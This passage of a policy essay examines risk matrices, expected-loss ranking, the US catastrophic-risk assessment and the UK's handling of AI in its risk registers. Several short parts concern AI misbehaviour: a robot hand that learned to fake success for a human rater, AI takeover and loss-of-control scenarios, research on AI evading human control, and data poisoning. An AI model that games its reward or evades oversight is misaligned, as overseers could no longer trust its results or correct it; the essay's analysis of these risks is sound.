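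Cox then asked what rules a sensible matrix should obey. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains his proof. Probability and impact each run from 0 to 1, and risk is one multiplied by the other. Green cells have the lowest priority, red cells the highest, and any other colour is intermediate. Cox set three conditions:

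- Weak consistency: every point in a red cell has a higher risk than every point in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a line that slopes upwards from a green cell to a red one must pass through an intermediate colour.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks should have the same colour. This is impossible to achieve exactly, because points of equal risk lie on a curve and the edges of cells are straight. Cox therefore required it only for red and green.

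Weak consistency means that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. On the British grid, probability increases from left to right and impact from bottom to top. Suppose a green cell lies to the left of a red one and their shared edge is at a probability of 0.6. A point in the green cell with a probability of 0.59 and an impact of 0.55 has a risk of about 0.32, while a point in the red cell with a probability of 0.61 and an impact of 0.45 has a risk of about 0.27. The green point has the higher risk, which violates weak consistency. The same thing happens at any shared edge, because the curves of equal risk always slope downwards and cross it.

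No red cell can be in the leftmost column or the bottom row. Suppose each axis has five equal bands and the bottom left cell is green. That cell contains a point where probability and impact are both 0.19, with a risk of about 0.036. The top left cell contains a point with a probability of 0.01 and an impact of 0.9, with a risk of only 0.009. If the top left cell were red, it would contain a smaller risk than one in a green cell. The same is true of every other cell along these two edges, since either probability or impact can be close to zero there.

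Adding the other two conditions, Cox concluded that the leftmost column and bottom row must be entirely green, and that the second column and second row cannot contain any red. For a matrix with three colours and three bands on each axis, the only possible colouring has five green cells, three yellow cells and one red cell in the top right. Many real matrices break these rules. According to an article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, most of the papers it examined did not assign colours consistently, and some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

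Cox's theorem would require planners to give the rarest catastrophes the same colour as trivial accidents if impact had a maximum, but the top British band has none. The top left cell of the British matrix can't be red, because it includes catastrophes with almost no chance of happening. It also includes an event with a 0.2% chance of killing all 69 million residents, or nearly 138,000 expected deaths. A hazard that only just reaches the top right cell, with a 25% chance of killing 1,001 people, has about 250 expected deaths. So if the top right cell is red, the top left one can't be green either.

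Only an intermediate colour is consistent for the corner of the matrix that holds severe but unlikely risks, so the 2019 guidance was right to leave those risks to judgement. But officials can only judge them well if they have the estimates of deaths and probability that the matrix leaves out.

### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox also found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" if the more severe hazards are also the less frequent ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe his example, a matrix with two bands on each axis. A hazard that is low on both axes gets a low rating, and one that is high on only one axis gets a medium rating. Frequency falls in a straight line as severity rises:

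frequency = z − severity

Suppose that a hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity, that its risk is frequency times severity, and that the matrix divides each axis at 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14. The matrix rates it low because its severity and frequency are both below 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05 and a risk of 0.035, a quarter as much, but the matrix rates it medium because its severity is above 0.5.

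The same reversal occurs for every such pair. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, so the greatest risks are in the middle of the line, where neither number is high enough for a medium rating. Someone who used this matrix to compare a hazard rated low with one rated medium would always be wrong about which was worse, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

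Vatanpour and colleagues tested the idea on Canadian data about 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. Even so, the matrix never rated a real infection low and a less risky one medium. Such reversals appeared only after the researchers added four invented data points, generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. The matrix did lose a lot of detail, since the infections it rated low differed in risk by a factor of 1,000. The test was small, and the researchers assigned the severity values by judgement, but it suggests that Cox's worst case is less common than the loss of detail he described.

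The scores in the British register don't clearly meet the condition for Cox's worst case either. In the 2026 matrix, the average likelihood score is 2.9 for entries with an impact of 2, 2.8 for an impact of 3, and 3.2 for an impact of 4. Only the six catastrophic entries are noticeably less likely, averaging a little above 2. However, the matrix only includes hazards that passed the screening, which removes many very rare ones. The negative correlation is probably stronger among all the hazards a government could consider.

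### How assumptions change the order

A ranking can change even if nobody disputes the evidence. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson showed this in a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis* in March 2023. They invented six risks, labelled A to F, with different probabilities and consequences, and ranked them by expected deaths. They then varied four assumptions:

- whether the scenario was a challenging one or the worst case
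- whether assessors looked one year or 50 years ahead
- whether they discounted future harm by 0% or 3% a year
- which decision rule they used to set priorities

The order of the risks changed in seven of the eight analyses. Boyd and Wilson chose the six risks to illustrate the problem, so we cannot infer from the result how often a real national ranking would change. It does show that officials can change their priorities through choices that most readers of a register never see.

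The time horizon and discount rate can matter. Suppose one hazard causes 100 expected deaths every year, while another causes 10 in the first year, rising by 8% a year.

| Assumption | Steady hazard | Growing hazard |
|---|---|---|
| First year only | 100 | 10 |
| 50 years, no discounting | 5,000 | About 5,740 |
| 50 years, discounted at 3% | About 2,650 | About 2,000 |

The growing hazard is worse only if we look 50 years ahead and give future deaths the same weight as present ones. We cannot choose between the three rows by collecting more data, because the choice depends on how much the future should count.

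When Boyd and Wilson plotted their six risks, B, D and F appeared close together near the top right of the chart, which would be the area of highest priority. Yet D had 20 times as many expected deaths as B. A reader might notice this difference on a chart with labelled logarithmic axes, but could not see it on a coloured grid.

They also found few, if any, global catastrophes in five real national assessments. The Norwegian assessment mentioned in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not discuss the effects on the rest of the world. Kevin Kohler's ETH Zurich study of nine assessments found much the same gap.

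Boyd and Wilson used simple estimates to calculate that several existential risks each cause more expected deaths per year than all the usual natural hazards combined. They counted only people alive today, so the result holds even if future generations are given no weight, but it depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to the risks.

A large volcanic eruption is a less speculative global catastrophe. Wilson and Boyd give an annual probability of 1 in 625 for an eruption somewhere in the world on the scale of Mount Tambora's in 1815. Such an eruption could devastate global agriculture, but they found no mention of it in the Swiss or British assessments. At that rate, the chance over five years is about 0.8%, enough for a likelihood score of 2 in Britain, so low likelihood cannot explain the omission.

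Boyd and Wilson want governments to agree on the assumptions before ranking risks, and to consult both experts and the public. They propose a free online tool that would let people explore the risks and how the assumptions affect them. The tool would be useful even if few members of the public used it, because officials would have to publish the assumptions first.

### Why officials keep the matrix

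Britain's Cabinet Office says the matrix is meant for comparing risks and informing contingency planning, and officials do not present it as an exact calculation. The Cabinet Office says it uses non-linear scales so that very different risks can appear on the same chart. The boxes get larger towards the top right as a reminder of this. On a linear chart 10 centimetres high, with the pandemic's 840,000 deaths at the top, an accident that killed 1,000 people would be about a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom, and most of the register's risks would form a single line of dots.

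Logarithmic axes also place hazards with the same expected loss on a straight diagonal line, so a reader can compare two hazards by checking which is on the higher diagonal. This works only if each dot is in its true position, and on the British matrix extremes are not, because they fall in open-ended bands.

The matrix's strengths also include ease of use and quick ranking, according to an international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote. The same standard warns that ratings vary considerably from person to person and that risks on a matrix cannot be added up. Ten unrelated catastrophes, each with a 0.1% chance, would appear as ten dots in the same corner, and the matrix would not show that the country had about a 1% chance of suffering at least one of them.

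Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should use matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. This is sensible advice for emergency planning, where officials can read the full scenario before they write a plan. It is harder to follow when ministers divide a budget, because reducing hazard B's chance from 0.1% to 0.05% would reduce expected deaths by 2,500 without changing any score.

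### The trouble with expected loss

Ranking by expected loss would correct these errors, but officials have good reason to be wary of it. If a hazard is destructive enough, its rank depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that nobody knows well. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, explains that such estimates are weak because some events are extremely rare, some have never happened, and others involve several interacting risks. For events without precedent, researchers mostly have to rely on experts' subjective judgement.

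*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses three models to estimate how likely a biological catastrophe is to cause human extinction. The estimates range from 1.6 in a million to 2 in 100 per century, so the highest is more than 12,000 times the lowest. The study assumes that spending $250 billion would reduce the risk by 1%, and that extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ years of life, including those of future generations. Each year of life saved would then cost between about 12 cents and $1,600. Saving a year of life from ordinary biological disasters costs at least $250,000, so reducing the risk of extinction is the better investment under all three models.

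But if we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, and keep the study's assumption of 50 years per life, the cost of preventing extinction rises to between about $3,000 and $38 million per year of life, compared with $250,000 to $2.5 million for ordinary disasters. Preventing extinction could then be a far better or far worse investment than preventing ordinary disasters, depending on which model is right. A government that doesn't want to count future generations can't tell which without better evidence about the probability of extinction.

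Probability estimates can change greatly even for a hazard with physical records. Boyd and Wilson note that the Swiss put the annual chance of a certain extreme solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. If the damage stayed the same, the expected loss would fall by 95%. Later evidence from tree rings suggested that large solar storms might be much more common than scientists had thought, which could raise the estimate again.

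Using expected loss can also encourage exaggeration. If consequences have no upper limit, someone who wants money for a particular hazard can always imagine a worse version. Critics can dispute the probability, but they may have no better evidence than the person who proposed it.

These are reasons to distrust a precise ranking, but they don't justify leaving a hazard out, because that treats its expected loss as zero. A matrix also requires an estimate of likelihood, so it doesn't avoid the uncertainty. Officials could instead publish the highest and lowest credible values of the expected loss. If a hazard ranked near the top of the list at the highest value and near the bottom at the lowest, ministers would know that they should probably fund research before a large stockpile.

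### The Swiss ranking in francs

A government can publish a ranking by expected loss, as Switzerland does. Alongside its matrices, the Federal Office for Civil Protection prints a list of the ten greatest non-malicious risks, in billions of francs per year. In order, they are pandemics, electricity shortages, earthquakes, the arrival of large numbers of people seeking protection, inland flooding, windstorms, drought, power cuts, heatwaves and rockfall.

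The method would correctly rank B above A. If we spread the chances evenly over five years, the expected deaths are 10 a year for A and 1,000 a year for B. At the Swiss value of CHF 7.4 million per death, this is CHF 74 million for A and CHF 7.4 billion for B. The scale on the Swiss chart goes up to CHF 10 billion, so B would be among the country's greatest risks.

That is true only if the experts write down 5 million deaths. If they chose the highest class on the Swiss scale, they would enter its standard value of 17,000, and B's expected loss would be about CHF 25 million a year, a third of A's. Wilson and Boyd met this problem when they used the Swiss method in a workshop on how nuclear war would affect a country not fighting in it. They found the top impact classes "seriously inadequate".

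The list also leaves out attacks and armed conflict, even though armed conflict is one of the two societal hazards with the greatest potential for damage.

### Area charts and curves

Boyd and Wilson also suggest an area chart called a treemap, in which each hazard is a rectangle sized by the harm it does. They sketched one for disaster deaths so far this century. Covid-19 fills 95% of it, even using the official death toll, which they consider conservative. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the 2008 cyclone in Myanmar and the 2010 Haiti earthquake each killed about 200,000 people, but they share the remaining 5% with every other disaster.

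A treemap makes the largest risk very hard to miss, and its areas can be added together. But a treemap of past deaths drawn in 2019 would have given almost no warning of Covid-19. To include disasters that have not happened, officials would have to draw expected deaths, which brings back the poorly known probabilities and makes them look more precise than they are. A treemap also hides smaller hazards. If it showed only A and B, A would fill about 1% of the area, although a hazard with a 10% chance of killing 500 people clearly deserves a plan.

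The most informative display is a loss exceedance curve, which shows how often events of each size or larger are likely to occur. To produce one, Krisper recommends that experts give ranges or probability distributions instead of scores. A computer draws thousands of random values from these and counts how often the loss exceeds each level. Decision-makers can then compare the curve with the risk they are willing to accept.

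The curve for A and B together is simple. For any toll up to 500 deaths, the expected number of events at least that large in five years is 0.1 + 0.001, or 0.101. Above 500 deaths only B counts, so the curve drops to 0.001 and stays there until 5 million. The area under the curve is the total expected toll:

(500 × 0.101) + (4,999,500 × 0.001) = 5,050 deaths

This equals A's 50 expected deaths plus B's 5,000. The reader can see both the total and that nearly all of it comes from one very unlikely event.

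A curve for a single hazard would remove the need to choose one scenario. A health department could see the chance of an epidemic that killed at least 1,000 people, 100,000 people or a million, then decide how far along the curve it wanted to prepare. Officials could draw a band around the curve to show where the experts are guessing, but they would still need some basis for estimating the far end of the curve. A curve for deaths would also leave out economic damage, so they would have to draw a second curve or put a price on each kind of harm.

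Officials could start by drawing curves for the only six entries in the 2026 matrix with the top impact score. Drawing them for all 87 standalone risks in the British register would take a lot of work, and a curve for a rail accident would probably add little. Officials might have to keep the curve for large-scale attacks secret, but they could publish those for pandemics, power cuts, water failures and the two nuclear accidents.

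## Assessments designed for catastrophic risks

National risk assessments grew out of emergency planning, so officials have had to fit the largest disasters into a method that works best for floods and train crashes. The United States has tried a separate assessment for global catastrophic risks. In Britain, a parliamentary committee and several of its witnesses instead proposed changes to the main assessment. We can ask whether each method allows for unprecedented hazards, helps people compare them, and requires anyone to act on the results.

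### What Congress ordered

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022, and its main provisions are in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the US Code. The Act makes the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for assessing global catastrophic and existential risk. They must coordinate with representatives of many other officials, including the president's national security adviser, the head of NASA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Their first report to Congress was due within a year, and another is due every ten years.

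Each report must include:

- a comprehensive list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones
- expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years
- separate estimates of likelihood and consequences for the most worrying threats, where these are feasible and credible
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years
- the factors that limit the assessment, and how research or money could overcome them

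Congress required neither a minimum probability nor a precedent, so a hazard that the British probability threshold or the Swiss precedent rule would exclude can still qualify. Congress's examples include threats from emerging technologies.

The Act also requires the Secretary to add an annex to each of the federal government's interagency disaster plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, planners must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces cannot help much. Because these assumptions do not depend on the cause, a plan that worked under them would be of some use after a nuclear war, a solar storm or a disaster nobody had thought of.

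The Act requires less than it appears to. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for the annex, so if nobody writes it, the later deadlines never start. The Secretary gets no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The strategy covers relief after a catastrophe, so the Act does not oblige anyone to make a catastrophe less likely. The original bill, described in *Senate Report 117-254*, would have set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, but the final Act leaves the work to the two officials.

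The first assessment was due in December 2023 but was published about ten months late, around the end of October 2024, according to Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*. The assessment's researchers described their work as a foundation for the Act's other requirements, which suggests that the annex and the exercise were still to come.

### Six hazards and few numbers

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) from RAND, a research organisation that runs a federally funded centre for the department. The report reviews the unclassified research on six hazards. It does not provide the comprehensive list that Congress had asked for, but it recommends continuing to look for new threats. RAND says the report estimates likelihood and consequences "where feasible".

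The researchers considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes the loss of health or of control over one's surroundings. They included the last three because a disaster could stop society from functioning while killing relatively few people. Their classes for deaths are "millions or fewer", tens of millions, hundreds of millions, and billions or more. An event that killed 840,000 people would be in the lowest class on this scale but the highest on the British one.

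The table summarises what they found about likelihood and evidence.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Few data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid or comet impact | Country-sized devastation about every 100,000 years, global devastation about every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
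| Severe climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little on accidents or engineered diseases |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that such eruptions occur, but incomplete records |

Only the two natural hazards have firm frequencies. Based on these, the chance over the Act's 30-year period is about 0.2% for a supereruption, 0.03% for an asteroid impact that could devastate a country, and 0.0003% for one that could devastate the world. The national-scale impact is at the old British minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the global one is 100 times less likely. The American assessment therefore includes a hazard that British officials would have excluded for its low likelihood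 alone.

For the other hazards, Willis and colleagues described how each catastrophe might unfold, which parts of the process scientists understand, and where people could intervene. They avoided relying on probabilities, arguing that the evidence was too thin and that even structured expert elicitation would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. They also thought that a common number would hide important differences between the hazards.

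The survey results in the AI chapter show the reason for this caution. In one study, 80 participants, 32 of whom had expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. Spread evenly over 25 years, this is about 1 in 500 a year, or roughly 30 times the rate for supereruptions. A ranking that showed only these two numbers would be misleading, because the figure for volcanoes comes from geology, while the figure for AI comes from opinions about a technology that is still changing.

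But leaving out the numbers makes the assessment less useful for setting priorities. Congress wanted an estimate of the total risk, and the summary of findings does not include one. A government with a billion dollars to spend on reducing catastrophic risk could use the assessment to find useful projects, but not to choose between a vaccine programme and an asteroid telescope. A wide range, with a rating of the evidence behind it, would have been more useful than no figure. The entry for nuclear war comes close to this, and readers can easily see from it how little the experts agree.

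The researchers charted the hazards by quality of evidence and geographic extent of harm instead of ranking them. One corner of the chart contains well-understood regional disasters, such as a small asteroid impact, for which existing emergency plans could work. Unaligned artificial general intelligence, a broadly capable AI system with goals that differ from ours, is among the global hazards with weak evidence. For those hazards, the researchers recommended research, stronger institutions, and strategies that hold up across many scenarios.

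RAND also recommended developing plans for a catastrophic risk once adequate evidence supports its assessment of that risk. Waiting is sensible if a plan is expensive and could address the wrong problem. However, like the British "under review" list, it can leave the least understood hazards with only research while the others get plans. The report isn't binding, and RAND notes that its results do not necessarily reflect the department's policy.

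### AI as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues treated AI differently from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. They compared it to pouring petrol on a fire, since it can make nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the failure of economies or governments more likely. This can happen if people use AI to cause harm, or if an AI system in an important role pursues the wrong goal or fails in unfamiliar conditions.

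In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grab a ball and rewarded it when a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to appear successful by hovering between the camera and the ball without grabbing it. A similar mismatch between the measured goal and the real one could be disastrous in a system that advises a military commander. In a nuclear example, a faulty system reports that an enemy attack is under way, and a human leader orders retaliation.

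The comparison is useful for finding places to intervene, but it makes AI's total contribution hard to see. Suppose AI raised the annual probability of five separate catastrophes from 1% to 1.1% each. The change would look small in each assessment, but together the increases would add about half a percentage point to the annual probability of a catastrophe, which is half the original probability of any one of the five. If each hazard has a different owner, there may be nobody who adds up these increases.

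Willis and colleagues separately considered the possibility of AI taking control from humans. They called its likelihood over a century unknowable, found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years, and described the scenarios as thought exercises. But elsewhere they warned readers not to confuse low confidence with low probability. By that standard, the lack of compelling evidence is not a reason to think a takeover unlikely, especially since they had little evidence of any kind.

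Their options for reducing the risk included safer development, human oversight of important decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development. They considered response and recovery "not applicable" to AI because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. That goes too far, because if an AI system helped to cause a long power cut or a pandemic, people would need the same electricity, food and medical care as after any other. The annex that Congress ordered could provide for those needs without an exact prediction of what the system would do.

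### What has changed in AI since 2024

Willis and colleagues described existing AI systems as narrow, each suited to one kind of mental task, and reported disagreement about whether language models were a significant step towards general intelligence. The description of AI systems as narrow is out of date, because a single system can now write software, search the web and interpret images.

The evidence about AI can also change between assessments, so the Act's ten-year cycle, though reasonable for supervolcanoes, is far too slow for AI. If an AI system broke into a real company's network during a security test, for example, assessors could learn how well human oversight and monitoring had worked, but the next assessment is not due until December 2033.

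### Evidence from inside the British system

The British proposals would change the existing assessment instead of adding a second one. Many came from a House of Lords committee inquiry that received 99 written submissions. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, drew on twelve interviews with current and former civil servants, mostly from before Covid-19. He had a professional interest in the subject because he worked with a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, but he thought the UK managed risk reasonably well compared with other countries.

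Hilton objected that officials were using the 1 in 100,000 floor to exclude risks whose likelihood nobody could estimate well. He also found that they relied too heavily on recent events. They added volcanic ash to the assessment in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s suggested that such an event was highly probable. Disinformation appeared in the public register only in 2020, after it led to attacks on mobile phone masts.

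His most original criticism was of how officials choose the reasonable worst case. He found that the influenza scenario partly reflected what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". That is a fair way to choose the size of a stockpile, but officials also use these scenarios to compare risks, and it is a poor way to measure a danger. If a health service can prepare for at most 750,000 deaths, and officials choose the scenario to match, they will not learn from it that a worse epidemic could overwhelm the service.

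According to Hilton, a financial crisis appeared to be 10 times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging in the 2020 register than in another government estimate, which made its expected loss 100,000 times smaller. He also objected to the cap on the impact scale, which gives the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19 the same score as far smaller disasters.

Hilton found that nobody at the centre of government could make departments write adequate plans, and that departments had no pool of experts to help them. Some civil servants told him that senior decision-makers would not engage with a risk unless it was concrete and imminent. He wanted an independent chief risk officer with a supporting unit. He also praised the long-term flood plan for the Thames Estuary, which planners can adjust if the sea rises faster or slower than expected. This approach suits hazards with uncertain probabilities,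 because planners can agree now on what to do if conditions get worse.

### What the Lords committee proposed

The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) draws on evidence from 85 witnesses and a restricted version of the security assessment. The committee concluded that the assessment was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks and that its matrix could give false confidence. The committee's clearest example was the 2017 public register, in which officials expected an emerging infectious disease to kill up to 100 people. In a later debate on the report (House of Lords, 2023), the chair compared that figure with some 211,000 deaths from Covid-19.

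The committee also heard that officials averaged the scores for different kinds of harm. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, said the resulting impact score was not meaningful and wanted the separate effects published. The wording of the government's 2026 guide suggests that officials have since changed this rule.

The committee's main proposal was a "National Security Risk and Resilience Assessment", organised around common consequences and linked to emergency plans. A smaller list would cover very high-consequence risks and those that need specialised planning. The committee also wanted several scenarios for risks that could take different forms, and the inclusion of some cascading disasters. Assessors would look five years ahead, or 15 for unlikely, chronic and especially significant risks. They would update the assessment every year and review fast-changing risks more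 often. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute had warned that officials could miss how quickly a technological risk becomes likely, which they called its "velocity".

All this would take a lot of work, and the committee also complained that the assessment was already too long. The smaller list is the best way to deal with both problems, because officials could write several scenarios and a 15-year outlook for only the worst risks and keep the rest of the assessment short.

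The committee also recommended grouping risks with a system devised by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn. He named his six classes after figures from Greek mythology:

| Class | Main feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | High impact, low probability | Nuclear energy |
| Cyclops | High impact, uncertain probability | Earthquakes |
| Pythia | Impact and probability both highly uncertain | Human intervention in ecosystems |
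| Pandora's box | Both uncertain, with lasting and widespread damage | Organic pollutants |
| Cassandra | Likely and severe, but delayed | Climate change |
| Medusa | Unlikely and minor, but publicly feared | Mobile phone use |

The classes separate hazards that experts know to be unlikely from those whose likelihood they don't know. The British matrix can put both kinds in the same column. The classification therefore covers unprecedented hazards and includes guidance on managing them, but it does not rank hazards within a class.

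### Starting from vulnerabilities

Several witnesses suggested reversing the usual order of the assessment. Officials normally begin with a cause, such as a flood, and estimate its effects. In a vulnerability-based assessment, they would begin with something the country depends on, such as its electricity supply, and ask what would happen if it failed. They would then trace the effects on other services, find the points where a failure would do the most damage, and decide whether to protect those points or provide backups.

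Jim Hall, an infrastructure researcher, told the committee that in one analysis, 40% of simulated failures in the electricity system caused failures in other infrastructure. He also said that 15% of homes were at risk from flooding, but 60% depended on infrastructure that was at risk. Planners who looked only at maps of flooded homes would miss most of the households a flood could affect.

Vulnerability assessments can help with unprecedented hazards, because a backup water pump is useful even if nobody predicted why the main one would fail. British officials plan for the consequences that different risks share, but they base those plans on the risks they have assessed, so a hazard missing from their list cannot affect the plans. A vulnerability assessment could still reveal the weaknesses that such a hazard would expose.

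Likelihood still matters when money is short. Suppose the failure of one substation would cut off 2 million people and the failure of another 50,000. If planners ignored likelihood, they would protect the first. But if the second is on a flood plain and fails 100 times as often, it causes two and a half times as much disruption over the long run. The committee sensibly recommended adding a matrix of impact and vulnerability to the existing one, so that officials could keep their estimates of likelihood.

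The method is also much better at limiting damage than at preventing disasters. Spare generators make a hospital safer in a power cut, but they don't stop anyone from releasing an engineered disease. Tests of single failures can also miss an intelligent attacker, who may disable the main system and its backup together. A network with 1,000 important points has 499,500 possible pairs of failures, so planners would need computer models to find the most dangerous ones. If a disaster killed most of the engineers, the country could not repair even a well-designed network.

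### The government's answer

In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers agreed with the spirit of the report. They accepted many of its recommendations, rejected two and promised to consider others. They had already created a ministerial committee for national security and resilience, and they agreed to improve training in emergency planning and long-term forecasting.

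Ministers were more cautious about proposals that would have given outsiders power over departments. The Lords committee wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a chief risk officer, to audit the country's preparations. Ministers put off the decision until after two other reviews, including the Covid-19 inquiry. They worried that a new body might make the departments that manage each risk less accountable. The concern is reasonable because a department could start to treat preparedness as the auditor's job. But departments had already failed to act on what they learned under the existing arrangement.

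In 2016 officials rehearsed a large outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome, a coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice. They recorded lessons including the need for clear choices between quarantine and self-isolation, and for instruction in using protective equipment. A larger influenza exercise that year, Cygnus, showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The committee found that the government had not implemented central lessons from Cygnus before Covid-19 arrived. Better scenarios would not have fixed this failure to implement lessons, since officials had already rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak.

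The government has since adopted some of the committee's recommendations, including the five-year outlook for non-malicious risks and some linked scenarios, but it still uses a single worst case. The committee could not press for the rest because the House of Lords had appointed it for a single inquiry, and it ceased to exist when it published its report.

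## Where AI appears in national risk assessments

By late 2026 the British government was preparing for emergencies in which AI systems cause harm on their own, but its guide to the national risk register still classed AI as a chronic risk. Switzerland's list of hazards includes none for AI. The American assessment of catastrophic risks treats AI mainly as something that makes other disasters more likely. These choices determine whether officials have to write a scenario for AI, score it and test national plans against it.

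### From the 2023 register to the Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government said in the foreword to its 2023 register that AI was transforming the world and brought both opportunities and risks. But AI had no entry among the scored risks, because officials classed it as a chronic risk and had just moved chronic risks out of the register. The government had promised a separate process for these risks, which took about two years to produce a public result.

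The UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. It lists 26 risks, from climate change to fraud, and puts AI in a group on technology and cyber security. Only 25 of the risks have an analysis, because officials were still reviewing the one on end-to-end encryption. Officials chose the risks by consulting departments and outside experts. For each one, they reviewed the research, used workshops and existing government scenarios to imagine how it might develop, and mapped how it could affect other risks.

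Officials did not score any of the chronic risks, so the AI entry has no likelihood, impact rating or reasonable worst-case scenario. They explained that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective". This is true of some of AI's effects. If recruitment software is biased against certain applicants, it does a little harm every day, and it makes no sense to ask how likely that is to happen within five years. But without scores, a minister cannot use the list to tell whether AI is a greater danger than plant pests, which are also on it.

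The entry focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Most of it concerns harms that were already happening or that officials expected soon, such as biased decisions, convincing disinformation, fraud and the production of child sexual abuse material. Officials also warned about data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from. They thought automation could disrupt a range of industries and reduce income tax receipts if fewer people had jobs.

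Officials divided the outlook into "short-term trajectories" and "longer-term uncertainties" but gave no dates for either. In the short term, they thought that disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media, and that easier access to AI could help less sophisticated attackers. In the longer term, they were uncertain how many jobs would be lost and whether there would be an AI arms race, which would make it harder for countries to agree on how to manage misuse.

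Officials linked AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In both cases, a person uses AI to do harm. Officials did not discuss loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Their closest reference to it was a warning that rapid advances could outpace safety measures.

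In the analysis, officials also suggested that organisations running their own workshops look from one year to 20 years ahead, start with a session in which nobody rejects an idea as too improbable, and keep the most challenging scenario. But they warned against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad. That warning is reasonable for a company planning its recruitment, but in an assessment of extreme risks it could lead people to drop the scenarios they most need to examine. The officials' own example is a mild one, in which criminals use AI to design ransomware and firms can't hire enough skilled people to defend themselves.

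### A separate register for AI

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. He said that officials kept all the register's risks under review to make sure they were the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning. He added that AI was already in the 2025 register, as a chronic risk, and in the Chronic Risks Analysis. He also pointed to a separate AI risk register, held by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

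Officials had therefore written loss-of-control scenarios by early 2026, which weakens any argument that the risk is too vague to describe. Jarvis did not say what happens in the scenarios, how likely officials think they are, or how they compare with a pandemic or a flood.

A separate register lets specialists describe many kinds of AI failure without fitting each into a format designed for emergencies, and revise their work whenever the technology changes. But it also makes AI harder to compare with other dangers, and comparing dangers is one of the main purposes of a national assessment.

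It may also leave AI out of the tests that follow from the national assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), officials checked 23 response capabilities against a set of reasonable worst-case scenarios, and a dedicated team challenged the results. The government is also setting up independent panels to examine its plans for the largest crises in the classified assessment. If a scenario exists only in one department's register, neither exercise has to include it. The classified assessment may contain an AI scenario, since the public register leaves out some highly sensitive risks, but Jarvis did not mention one.

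A second parliamentary question, asked the same day, was how the science department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the department without giving a definition. He said many experts took the possibility seriously. He also described research by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, into abilities that could help a system evade human control. The Alignment Project, a funding scheme, was distributing up to £27 million for work on making AI systems follow human goals.

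Without a shared definition of "loss of control", estimates of its likelihood could be meaningless. One department might count a trading program that runs for an hour before anyone can stop it, while another might count only a system that nobody can ever shut down. Their estimates could differ by a factor of thousands.

It is also unclear who is now responsible for the AI register. The science department issued none of the government's October 2026 announcements on AI, so the responsibility may have moved.

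### What the 2026 register added

The UK government added several digital risks to the July 2026 register, which has 95 entries including its linked scenarios. One is "digital resilience failure", based on the global IT outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Two others are a cyber attack on data infrastructure and a disruption to it. The government also added entries on a cyber attack on water infrastructure and on interference in democracy.

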